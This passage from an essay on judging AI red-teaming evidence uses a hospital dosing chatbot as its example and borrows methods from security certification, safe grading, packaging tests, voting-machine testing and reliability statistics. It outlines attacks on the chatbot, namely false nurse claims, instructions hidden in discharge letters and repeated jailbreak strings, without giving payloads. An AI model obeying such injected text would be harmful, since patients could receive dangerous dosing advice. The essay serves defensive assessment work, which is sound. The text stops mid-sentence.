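Other rules in the directive make this a poor strategy. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for example because the technology is complex. The developer may rebut the presumption, but it would need good evidence about how the chatbot behaves in Spanish, and the test it skipped was the most obvious way to get that evidence.

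The developer could instead try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, so the developer's own ignorance should not be enough. It would have trouble with this defence if a Spanish-speaking tester could have found the problem in an afternoon. It would have a better chance with a new kind of attack, at least in countries that keep the defence, since member states may restrict it. But the relevant period includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so once researchers publish the attack, a developer that can still update its chatbot will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

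The directive also does not reduce a developer's liability for a defect when an attacker helped cause the damage, for example by hiding an instruction in a discharge letter that the chatbot then follows. The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove that liability, so a patient who deliberately tricked the chatbot into giving him dangerous advice could receive less compensation, or none.

These rules help only after someone has been harmed. Before approval, an assessor can decline to treat missing evidence as favourable. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT security, a verdict stays inconclusive until the evaluator has done the work. Under the same approach, the hospital's developer would have to pay for the Spanish tests or accept a narrower approval.

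### When a lack of findings is reassuring

Developers may be tempted to argue that the chatbot is safe in Spanish because nobody has found a problem there. This argument needs a reason to think that somebody would have found the problem if it existed. Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the chatbot has a serious Spanish-language weakness. If skilled Spanish-speaking testers would find such a weakness 90 percent of the time, and they find nothing, she can lower her estimate to about 2 percent:

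(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If the testers speak little Spanish and would find it only 10 percent of the time, the same clean result lowers her estimate only to about 18 percent. If nobody ran a test, it stays at 20 percent. (The sums assume that the testers never report a weakness that isn't there.)

An assessor therefore needs to know how good an unsuccessful attack was. But CCC's *CLS Publication #2*, which sets the testing rules for Singapore's cybersecurity labelling scheme for connected devices, lets a laboratory describe its penetration tests at a high level and requires the detailed set-up only for attacks that succeeded. This makes sense for reproducing and fixing a fault, but it omits much of what an assessor would need to judge whether a clean result is reassuring. The laboratory must present its results in a meeting, and the authority can order more testing if it considers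 the work inadequate. Its officials would have to ask at that meeting how each failed attack worked.

Experience in use can fill part of the gap. If thousands of Spanish-speaking patients had used the chatbot for a year, and pharmacists checking its advice had found no dangerous answers, that would be useful evidence about its safety in ordinary use. It would be weak evidence about attacks unless some patients had tried to break the chatbot. If the hospital had no way to detect bad advice, it could not learn much even about ordinary use.

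### What an AI developer can borrow

Many accepted reasons for skipping a test depend on a finite list, such as the clauses of a standard, the sizes of a screw or the branches of a program. The hospital's developer has no list of everything a patient might type. It also cannot yet rely much on harmonised standards for AI, which the EU has been slow to produce.

The developer can sometimes argue that a test does not apply. If the chatbot has no connection to the pharmacy's ordering system, the assessor does not need tests in which an attacker uses the chatbot to place a false order. She should make the exemption lapse if the developer adds a connection. She should be much more sceptical of an argument that patients would never paste in a strange document, because an attacker can choose to do so.

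Worst-case testing is harder to apply to AI models than to screws, because models can't be ranked from weakest to strongest in the same way. A crude trick might work on a small model but not a larger one, while a request in cipher might work only on the larger one because the small model can't decode it. It is more dependable to compare the chatbot with and without a filter that can only block answers. In any single exchange, the unfiltered version is at least as easy to break, so the developer could test that version and apply a result with no failures to both. It could not do this with a filter that rewrites answers, because the rewriting might introduce an error.

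Structural coverage is almost useless for the language model itself, because the model runs much the same arithmetic on every prompt and a single harmless question could exercise nearly all of its code. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for the inside of neural networks, but these have their own problems. Structural coverage is better suited to the ordinary software around the model. If a program checks a patient's identity and decides whether to forward a prescription request, engineers can test those decisions as thoroughly as they would test the decisions in aircraft software.

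The aviation rule for leftover code is also useful for the whole chatbot. Anything untested that users can reach should be tested, disabled or justified in writing. For the missing Spanish tests, the developer can hire Spanish-speaking attackers, or limit the chatbot to English and check that users can't get around the limit. To leave Spanish available untested, the developer would need evidence that the chatbot's safeguards work equally well in both languages, and the assessor should not accept the English results as that evidence.

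The developer can borrow three practices from road safety: searching deliberately for unknown hazards, auditing that search and monitoring after release. It has less reason than a carmaker to expect that success in known scenarios will carry over to unknown ones, because an attacker, unlike bad weather, can try one message after another until the chatbot fails. If the hospital relies on monitoring, it needs staff who can spot a successful attack and switch off the affected function within hours, before others copy the attack.

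## Product schemes that certify by attacking the product

The hospital's assessor needs to know how hard testers must try to break the chatbot before their failure counts as evidence. Standards bodies have had to answer this question for products that people deliberately try to break into. Laboratories cut into safes with power tools and ask small children to open pill bottles, and they approve the products that hold out for long enough, even if someone could eventually get in.

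### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria cover products such as smart cards, firewalls and encrypted drives. A maker describes what its product protects, chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis and pays a licensed laboratory to attack the product. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

| Level | What the evaluator studies | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest tolerable score for a successful attack |
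|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources and user guidance | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Design documents as well | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Source code or circuit designs as well | Enhanced-basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | The same material, more methodically | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same material, more methodically | High | 25 |

The evaluator first checks that the product is set up as the maker's instructions describe. He searches public sources for weaknesses in products of the same type and, from the second level up, also analyses the design for new ones. He drops any weakness that the product's intended environment rules out, such as an attack over the internet on a machine that the buyer must keep offline. He then devises and runs an attack for each remaining weakness, and records it in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

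He then scores what a real attacker would need to carry out the attack. This score, called the attack potential, is the sum of points for five factors. Suppose he plays a thief who has stolen an encrypted USB drive. He is an expert in attacking chips and works from published data sheets. After three weeks with an oscilloscope and a device for disturbing the power supply, he finds that a brief drop in voltage makes the drive skip its password check.

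| Factor | Points on the general scale | The stolen drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 for more than six months | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 |
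| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several kinds of custom-built 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

This attack scores 14 points, which puts it beyond an enhanced-basic attacker. The drive can still pass if the maker chose AVA_VAN.3, but it fails if the maker chose AVA_VAN.4. If the evaluator had needed only two weeks, the score would have been 12 and the drive would have failed at AVA_VAN.3 too.

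An attack that scores above the claimed level becomes a residual vulnerability. The evaluator describes it in the report to the certification body, and the product passes. A drive can be certified even after the laboratory has broken into it, because the maker claimed only that it would resist attackers up to a stated strength. With enough time and equipment, someone can extract the secrets from almost any chip, so a scheme that failed products for any successful attack would certify almost nothing.

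The buyer, however, may never learn of the attack, because the full evaluation report is usually confidential. An empty list of residual vulnerabilities isn't reassuring either, because evaluators don't have to look for attacks above the claimed level, though they report any they happen to find. A certificate at AVA_VAN.3 is therefore no evidence of how the drive would fare against an attacker with moderate attack potential.

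Attacks also get easier. If someone published the exact timing of the voltage drop, a proficient hobbyist with the same equipment could open a stolen drive in an afternoon. That attack scores 7, so the drive would fail at every level even though it had not changed. For smart cards, evaluators use a different table that scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, which makes this risk easier to see.

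Under the scheme, expert groups publish security requirements for common product types, such as network equipment, and the activities an evaluator must carry out to check them. An evaluator who completes all the activities successfully normally gives a pass and must justify any other verdict. An evaluator who cannot complete one of them normally gives a fail.

A verdict can stay inconclusive only while the evaluator still has work to do. If he can't do that work, perhaps because the maker won't supply a version of the product he can test, nobody has shown that the product meets the requirement. That gap counts against the product, because otherwise a maker could benefit from making its product hard to test. For the same reason, the 40 attacks on the hospital's chatbot that timed out should hold up approval until the developer gets them to run.

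### The easiest way into a safe

EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and strongrooms, measures an attack in resistance units. The laboratory's testers study the maker's drawings, look for weak points and choose the attacks they expect to cost the fewest units. Each kind of tool has a rate in units per minute, and a more powerful tool has a higher rate. Many tools also have a fixed value that testers add once, however long they use the tool. The score for an attack is:

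resistance value = (minutes of work × the tool's rate, added up over all tools) + fixed values

A minute with a heavy cutter therefore counts for more units than a minute with a crowbar. A safe must be stronger to resist the cutter for the same time, and a burglar is less likely to bring a cutter.

Suppose a team uses a tool that counts for 7.5 units per minute plus a fixed 15 units. The team cuts through the door of a safe in 12 minutes, which gives 7.5 × 12 + 15 = 105 units. On an identical safe, the team cuts through the side near the bolts in 6 minutes, which gives 60. A safe earns grade I if it withstands 50 units before the testers gain complete access, meaning that they open the door or make a large hole. Grade II requires 80 units and grade III requires 120. (Lower thresholds apply to a hole just big enough for a hand.) The safe gets grade I because the lower result determines its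 grade, although the door alone would have earned grade II.

The easiest successful attack sets the grade because a burglar can choose where to cut. If the laboratory averaged the two scores, it would get 82.5 units and award grade II, but a burglar who knew about the weak side could get in with an attack that scores only 60. A thicker door would raise the average without slowing that burglar down.

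The lowest score a team finds is an upper limit on the safe's real resistance. Another team might notice a gap beside the lock and get in with a score of 40 units. More searching can lower the result but not raise it, so the grade depends on how well the testers find weak points. Studying the drawings helps them because it gives them knowledge that most burglars lack.

Testers can stop once a safe has passed the threshold for its intended grade, so they may never learn how much longer it would have lasted. A buyer who expects a better-equipped burglar has to buy a higher grade. Makers can also pay for extra tests with explosives or a diamond core drill. Safes that pass are marked EX for explosives or CD for the core drill, and if a safe has no EX mark, the buyer has no evidence of how well it resists explosives.

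### Four-year-olds as attackers

US law requires child-resistant packaging for many medicines and household chemicals. The packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, though the legal definition expressly allows for some of them to succeed. In the test set out in the federal rule 16 CFR 1700.20, real children try to open the packaging.

A panel has 50 children aged between 42 and 51 months, with set shares for each part of that range. No more than a fifth of them may come from the same site, so that the results don't rely on one unusual nursery school. A tester gives a pair of children the packages and asks the children to open them. After five minutes, the tester silently shows any child who hasn't succeeded how to open the package, and tells children who haven't used their teeth that they may. They then get another five minutes.

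The package passes if no more than 3 of the 50 children open it in the first five minutes and no more than 5 open it in the full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes, or 15 or more in the full ten. If the result falls in between, another 50 children are tested, because a borderline result could be due to chance. The rule allows up to 200 children. After 200, the package passes if no more than 30 (15 percent) opened it in the first five minutes and no more than 40 (20 percent) in the full ten.

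Blister packs need a different definition of failure because a child who pops out a single tablet may come to no harm. A child's test counts as a failure if the child gets at more than eight units, or at the number that could cause serious injury or illness if that is lower. For a very toxic drug, getting at one tablet may count as a failure.

In a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90 percent must also be able to open the packaging and, if it is reclosable, close it properly. A padlocked steel box would keep out every child, but a patient with arthritis might leave it open. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off, because a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would resist all attacks but would not help anyone who asks about them.

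Child-resistant packaging is unusually easy to test this way because a testing firm can recruit children from the population that the package has to resist. A four-year-old in a nursery school tries to open a bottle in much the same way as a four-year-old at home, and children who succeed don't publish instructions for others to follow. A pass rate of 85 percent is therefore a meaningful measure of how well the package resists children like those tested, but it doesn't measure how well it resists a seven-year-old, or a four-year-old left alone with a bottle for an hour.

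The hospital could copy this test for part of its claim. It could recruit 200 patients, ask them to get the chatbot to recommend more than the safe dose, show the unsuccessful ones a trick and let them try again. That would show fairly well what curious or desperate patients can do. The test would not work for skilled attackers, because nobody has a list of them to sample from, and the best of them may not want to take part.

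### A plan for attacking voting machines

In the mid-2000s, a committee that advises the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting machines, wanted laboratories to attack the machines before states bought them. The committee asked NIST to draft rules for testing by a team with the complete source code. The rules were not to exclude well-funded attackers or conspiracies involving the vendor's staff.

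Kelsey (2006), in *Issues in Open Ended Vulnerability Testing*, gives an example of what a checklist can miss. A Diebold voting system used smart cards with passwords that should have prevented copying, but the passwords were in the system's source code, which someone had posted on the internet by mistake. A laboratory that checked only whether the smart cards had passwords would have missed this problem.

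Under Kelsey's plan, the vendor would hand over enough machines to run a very small election, and the evaluators could destroy some of them. The vendor would also supply its source code, its instructions for election officials and a written argument for the system's security. *Test Methods*, a chapter of the 2007 draft federal guidelines that grew out of this work, adds earlier test reports and the tools needed to build the software.

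The evaluators would work under rules of engagement that set, for instance, how long an attacker can spend alone with a machine and which election jobs the attacker might hold. Kelsey wanted laboratories to publish these rules in full, since nobody can interpret a pass without them. A machine that passed on the assumption that every poll worker is honest would inspire less confidence than one that withstood a dishonest poll worker. He also warned that the rules could easily be so restrictive that the result meant nothing.

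### From guesses to attacks

NIST's *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing of Voting Machines* (2006) combines several ways of searching for flaws, including "ad hoc hacking", in which expert hackers try to break in. Most of the testing follows the flaw-hypothesis method, where a flaw hypothesis is a guess about how someone might break the system. NIST's *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing for Software Independent Voting Systems* (2007) describes this method in more detail.

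The team begins by studying the design and the code, looking for parts that the developer tested poorly. Its members then brainstorm ways to break in, without evaluating them yet. They add flaws known from similar systems, along with inputs that would trigger errors or run code that earlier tests never reached. After that, they cross out guesses that are implausible or that earlier tests have disproved. They rank the rest by likely yield, potential damage and the effort of testing them, and try them in that order.

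The team uses each result to form new hypotheses. For example, it might hypothesize that a poll worker could install altered software from a memory card. If the machine rejects the card because the software lacks a valid digital signature, the team might next ask whether the signing key is stored on the machine. The team tests individual machines first, then the connected system, and finally the system together with the locks, staff and procedures that protect it.

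The method produces a better record than most red-team reports. The team has to list every hypothesis it considered, explain why it rejected some, and describe how it tested others. NIST's 2007 paper also calls for a list of the hypotheses that the team did not test, with reasons such as high cost or low payoff. With such a list, the hospital's assessor would have known whether anyone had considered attacks in Spanish. The draft guidelines dropped this list. A careful reader could reconstruct most of it from the other lists, but not the reasons the hypotheses went untested.

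### What counts as breaking a voting machine

Kelsey thought earlier evaluators had spent too long turning serious weaknesses into complete attacks. He proposed a set of intermediate attack goals. The system would fail if an evaluator achieved any one of them, even if some other defence might have saved the election. One goal is to run unauthorised software on a voting machine. Another is to trigger an event that belongs in the machine's log without leaving an entry there. A third is to tamper with the computer that adds up the votes, starting with complete control of one voting machine.

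Kelsey wanted several layers of defence, because a real attacker may be cleverer and better funded than the evaluators. That last goal therefore applies even though an attacker should never gain control of a voting machine in the first place. The goals would also protect the laboratory's independence. The vendor pays the laboratory and may bring it more work later, so a vague standard would leave the two to negotiate the result. They would have little to negotiate if an evaluator had plainly installed unauthorised software.

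The system would also fail automatically if evaluators demonstrated a complete attack, such as insiders changing the outcome of an election. It would fail if the vendor's security argument ignored a relevant attack goal, or if its procedures were obviously impractical for election officials. Kelsey expected arguments over what counts as practical.

The draft guidelines make it even easier for the test team to fail a system. Under *Test Methods*, the team can give a plausible description, rather than carry out an attack, of how someone could use a flaw to change an election's outcome, stop people from voting or reveal their votes. A system also fails if any one person can defeat a security goal while everyone else follows the procedures.

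This saves time but risks false alarms, since an attack that looks plausible on paper may not work. Under NIST's 2007 paper, any serious vulnerability still in the system is grounds for non-compliance unless the laboratory can explain why nobody could exploit it. A vendor can't avoid this finding by arguing that the attack would be hard, because NIST assumed that attackers might be well funded and that most working attacks eventually become public.

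The vendor may fix the fault and resubmit the system. According to *Conformity Assessment Process*, another chapter of the draft guidelines, the corrected system is formally a different system, and the old version's failure is never "purged" entirely. The same chapter lists vulnerability testing among the methods of conformity assessment, alongside hardware and usability tests. The draft guidelines therefore treat open-ended attacks as compatible with certification.

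### How much effort is enough

The requirements for the team changed from one document to the next:

| Document | Team | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's paper of November 2006 | 3 to 7 experts, including at least one expert hacker | About 32 staff weeks for a system with 50,000 lines of code |
| NIST's paper of May 2007 | 3 to 5 experts | 9 to 30 staff weeks |
| Draft guidelines of 2007 | At least 3 security experts and 1 election expert | At least 12 staff weeks |

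NIST's estimate of 32 weeks comes from four experts working eight weeks each, at a cost of about $325,000. It assumed that the vendor had designed the system with security in mind and that other experts had already analysed it. NIST noted that all voting machines of the time were more complex than its example because they had large operating systems, and it expected the effort to grow much faster than the size of the code.

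The minimum in the draft guidelines is a little over a third of that estimate. A laboratory had to consider the system's size and complexity when setting the level of effort, so it might well have spent longer on a real machine. But a vendor choosing between laboratories would have had a reason to prefer one that stopped at 12 weeks.

No one could have justified a claim that a team would find every vulnerability in 12 weeks, or in 32. In several published attacks on voting systems that Kelsey had read, the evaluators seemed to have run out of time and money long before they had found all the vulnerabilities. Different evaluators often came up with different attacks, even when they had the same documents and one another's reports.

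A clean result therefore depends partly on the team that did the testing. A second team might have failed the same machine, and the overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how much both have missed. Kelsey accepted that this kind of testing would never be as repeatable as a checklist, but proposed standardising the rules of engagement, the goals and the criteria for failure. He thought a long list of attempted goals would give the public some confidence, but would not show how talented or diligent the team had been.

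### What became of the plan

The EAC never adopted the 2007 draft. *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton 2023) lists only three adopted versions of the guidelines, from 2005, 2015 and 2021. After commissioners left in 2009 and 2010, the agency lacked the quorum it needed to adopt anything until 2014. The 2015 version made relatively minor changes to the 2005 version. The 2021 version requires software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result, so voters depend less on testers finding every flaw.

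Laboratories now try to break into voting machines before testing them against the guidelines. According to Shanton, the EAC's procedure of November 2022 has laboratories carry out penetration testing and a preliminary source code review to check that a system is ready for that testing. Some members of Congress have proposed making penetration testing a legal requirement. In 2023, vendors could also request a voluntary, open-ended assessment from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

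Kelsey had no firm answer to how the EAC could tell whether a laboratory was good at attacking products, but he suggested testing the laboratories' competence. According to the EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), a NIST accreditation programme reviews each laboratory a year after its first accreditation and every two years after that. Reviewers can check a laboratory's equipment and staff qualifications fairly easily, but it is harder to check whether its testers would think of a new attack.

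### What AI red teaming lacks

These schemes all define the attacker and what counts as failure in advance. They also fix an amount of effort. The voting guidelines set a minimum effort for the testers, the packaging rule gives each child ten minutes, and the Common Criteria and the standard for safes set the minimum effort that a successful attack must require.

AI red teams can usually define failure well enough. A recommendation to take three times the safe dose of an opioid is about as clear a failure as a safe that has been opened. Testing effort is a bigger problem, because a developer can generally decide when to stop and, as Kaur's review showed, may not report exactly how much testing it did.

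AI red teaming most lacks a bounded attacker. A developer may say that its model resists "moderately skilled" attackers, but without a common scale nobody can compare that claim with another developer's or decide whether an attack refutes it. The Common Criteria table could be a starting point for such a scale. Attempt 214, the false claim to be a nurse, took no special skill. If the tester needed less than a day, the attack scores 0 and the hospital's chatbot would fail at every level.

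Suppose an expert with an ordinary computer spends three weeks developing a string of text that makes the chatbot ignore its safety instructions. That attack scores 10, with 4 points for time and 6 for expertise. At the two lowest levels, an evaluator would record it as a residual vulnerability and the chatbot could pass. If the expert then posts the string online, the score drops to 0 because anyone can paste it into the chatbot.

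The same thing can happen to a USB drive or a safe, but more slowly. Someone who reads about the voltage attack still needs a stolen drive and the right equipment, and a burglar who knows a safe's weak side still has to bring a power tool. Certifiers can tolerate difficult attacks on these products because most of them remain fairly difficult to repeat, whereas a text attack on a public chatbot may take almost no effort to reuse once someone has found it.

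The assessor could therefore score every attack by the effort needed to repeat it after publication. That would be cautious but very strict, since nearly every successful text attack would score close to 0 and few chatbots would pass. Unlike makers of safes, however, chatbot developers can change every copy of the product at once. The assessor could reasonably accept an attack that took a lot of effort to develop as a residual vulnerability if the developer has shown that it can spot copies of the attack and block them quickly. Otherwise, the assessor should score the attack by the effort needed to repeat it.

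Intermediate attack goals would be easier to borrow. For the hospital's chatbot, one goal could be to make it accept an unverified claim that the user is a nurse, and another could be to make it obey an instruction hidden in a discharge letter. The chatbot would fail if testers reached either goal, even if a filter caught the dangerous answer before the patient saw it. Testers would not have to spend days looking for a way past the filter, and the developer could not use the filter as an excuse to leave the weakness unfixed.

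The assessor could also set a minimum effort, such as 12 staff weeks. Given what Kelsey noticed about voting machines, the assessor would probably learn more from two teams working separately for six staff weeks each than from one team working for 12. Both teams would spend time learning how the chatbot works, so the hospital would get less attacking for its money, but it would depend less on one group's habits and blind spots.

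## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the hospital's assessor sets a minimum amount of testing, the testers complete it, and the chatbot gives no dangerous dosing advice during the tests. What she can conclude depends on how many attempts the testers made, how those attempts are related, and who will use the chatbot afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest when the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of failure.

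### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one prompt produces dangerous advice. The chance of n clean answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long clean run would be very lucky. Statisticians therefore find the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening, and reject anything higher:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

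p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 clean prompts, the rule gives a bound of 0.58 percent, and the exact equation gives Kaur's figure of 0.57 percent, or one prompt in 174. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean prompts.

The 95 percent confidence means that if testers used this method on many systems, the bound would be above the true failure rate at least 95 percent of the time. The probability that this particular chatbot fails on fewer than 0.57 percent of prompts also depends on what the assessor knew before the test, so it may not be 95 percent.

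### An attacker with a thousand tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If the chatbot fails on 0.57 percent of prompts, the chance that it survives 1,000 independent attempts is:

(1 − 0.0057)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

The attacker therefore succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, and has a 50 percent chance of succeeding within about 120 attempts. The true failure rate may be much lower than 0.57 percent, but 520 prompts without a failure are too few to show that.

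A safety claim therefore has to state how many attempts an attacker can make, as well as a bound on the failure rate per prompt. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts to have at most a 5 percent chance of success, the failure rate must be about 1 in 19,500 or lower. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 58,400 clean prompts. Testers need about 58 clean prompts for each attempt they expect an attacker to make, however many attempts that is.

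Limiting the number of attempts can take much less effort than running enough tests to cover more of them. If the hospital locks an account after five suspicious requests, about 290 clean prompts would support the same claim for one attacker, but not for a thousand attackers who share what they learn or for one attacker who can open a thousand accounts.

These calculations give every request the same chance of success, but real requests vary. Suppose 99 out of 100 dangerous requests never work, while the last one works 57 percent of the time. The average is still 0.57 percent. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of picking one that never works, but going through the whole list will usually succeed by the second pass.

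*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this variation by giving each harmful request its own success rate. Its method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also reports that an attack that looks weak on the first try can overtake a stronger one. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text started behind another attack and was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

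The method's predictions apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests that supplied the data. It also needs data from some successful attacks, so it is of little use when every attack failed.

### Lessons from reactor software

Nuclear engineers worked through this problem for the software that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the software at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) calculate that such a claim needs 4,603 failure-free tests for 99 percent confidence. By the same formula, a claim of no more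 than 1 failure in 10,000 needs about 46,050.

Reactor software suits this kind of testing. A simulator can produce emergencies in realistic proportions, the software starts afresh each time, and engineers know it should respond by shutting the reactor down. Red-teaming a chatbot meets these conditions less well. The attacks may not resemble real ones, the testers learn from one attempt to the next, and an expert may have to decide whether an answer is dangerous.

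Testing for much lower failure rates would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

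Chatbot testing is faster, because a developer can send prompts to thousands of copies at once. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that when computing makes long tests practical, other doubts matter more, including whether the test can detect a failure. If an automated judge catches only 80 percent of dangerous answers, the bound from 520 clean results rises from 0.57 to 0.72 percent. If the judge never detects a certain kind of dosing error, no number of prompts will reveal it.

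People often cite the two researchers as having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The researchers reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can afford.

Littlewood and Wright also consider what to do when a failure interrupts the run. The developer of a reactor system would have to fix the fault and test again. If it could simply repeat the same test after each failure, even a bad system would eventually pass, so they carry the evidence from the failed test forward. Starting from a requirement of 4,602 clean tests (their method needs one fewer), they calculate the length of the next run:

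| When the first failure happens | Clean tests required after the fix |
|---|---|
| On the first test | 6,634 |
| On test 1,000 | 5,635 |
| On test 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests a less reliable system than a late one does, so it leads to a longer retest. The rule assumes that the fix does not introduce a new fault. This may not hold for a chatbot, since retraining a model to correct one answer can change others.

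### Attackers search for weak points

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble actual use. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, testers run 3,000 tests without a failure across five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If actual use has the same mix, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the rarest class makes up 10.2 percent of actual use instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to about 4 percent. Another 300 tests in that class without a failure would lower it to about 0.2 percent.

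An attacker is the extreme case, because he can send every message from the class he thinks is weakest. Suppose the classes are kinds of attack on the hospital's chatbot, and the six tests covered instructions hidden in discharge letters. If an attacker uses only this method, the other 2,994 clean tests are irrelevant, and the six are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. If nobody had tested this kind of attack, the results would put no upper bound on its failure rate.

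To apply a bound to deployment, the hospital therefore has to assume that the test prompts represent the ones people will send. To justify that assumption, it would need a sample of attackers' messages, or enough tests of every kind of attack that an attacker would gain little by choosing one kind over another.

Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found clear differences. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so attack prompts should look different from them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' messages, so outside researchers have no good way to check the most important assumption, that the test prompts resemble real attacks.

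### Beliefs before the test

Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, which represents what the assessor believed beforehand and how strongly. The assessor can then calculate the chance that the next thousand attacks will all fail, which is more useful than the bound on the system's failure rate that the rule of three gives.

Suppose she begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean prompts, the chance that the next m are also clean is:

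(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

For 520 clean prompts and 1,000 further attempts, the chance that every further attempt fails is 521 ÷ 1,521, or about 34 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 66 percent chance of success, which would still give the hospital little reassurance. This is lower than the earlier figure of more than 99 percent because the calculation also counts the possibility that the true rate is far below the bound.

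*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result for systems that run continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. Engineers who can test for only 1,000 hours but want an even chance of a million failure-free hours essentially have to believe the system is that reliable before they test it.

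A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing needed if the assessor can justify it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a cautious method in which the assessor states only what she can defend. She might, for example, be 50 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the system among all those that fit her statement. In this case, that prior places the other 50 percent of her belief just above the failure rate she hopes to rule out.

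To become 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she would need this many clean, independent tests:

| Prior confidence that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5,710 |
| 50 percent | 3,270 |
| 90 percent | 830 |

The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than these tests. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources and found that each supports only modest claims. For example, if a company has used the same development method for five products and all five succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86 percent. This estimate assumes that the sixth product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. If the hospital's developer cites the clean record of an earlier chatbot,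 it has to explain why attacks that the old model resisted would also fail against the new one.

Salako and Zhao also show that more clean tests can eventually make an assessor less confident if she started with too little confidence in the system and suspects that failures come in clusters. She would expect a long clean run from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one whose next cluster of failures has not started. A few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering, and in some cases they justify more confidence than a perfect record.

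### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In a preprint, Kaur defines the evidential ceiling for a given testing budget as the largest factor by which one test result can change an assessor's odds that a system is unsafe. For a fixed set of prompts, no result can lower those odds more than a clean run.

The calculation compares an unsafe system, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which in most of Kaur's examples fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability from the unsafe system divided by its probability from the acceptable one:

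[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77. If the assessor had thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the clean run would lower her estimate of the probability that it is unsafe from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, Kaur calculates that even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe when the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A developer that could run a million prompts would lower this threshold tenfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is rarer than the threshold, because nobody has measured those rates well. If a harm is that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger sets of prompts for it and look for other kinds of evidence.

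The same formula shows when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the unsafe system fails about once in 750 prompts, and each then shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.4, in opposite directions. If the unsafe system fails less often than that, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run shifts the odds by less than 3 percent, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe.

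At higher failure rates, the clean run is stronger evidence. Kaur describes this as a clean run outweighing a single failure, but that is misleading once the unsafe system's failure rate passes about 0.27 percent, because one failure in 520 then also favours the safer system, as in the earlier comparison of 1 percent with 0.5 percent.

Kaur sets out a "claims ladder", which gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed for claims of different strengths. Three of its rows are:

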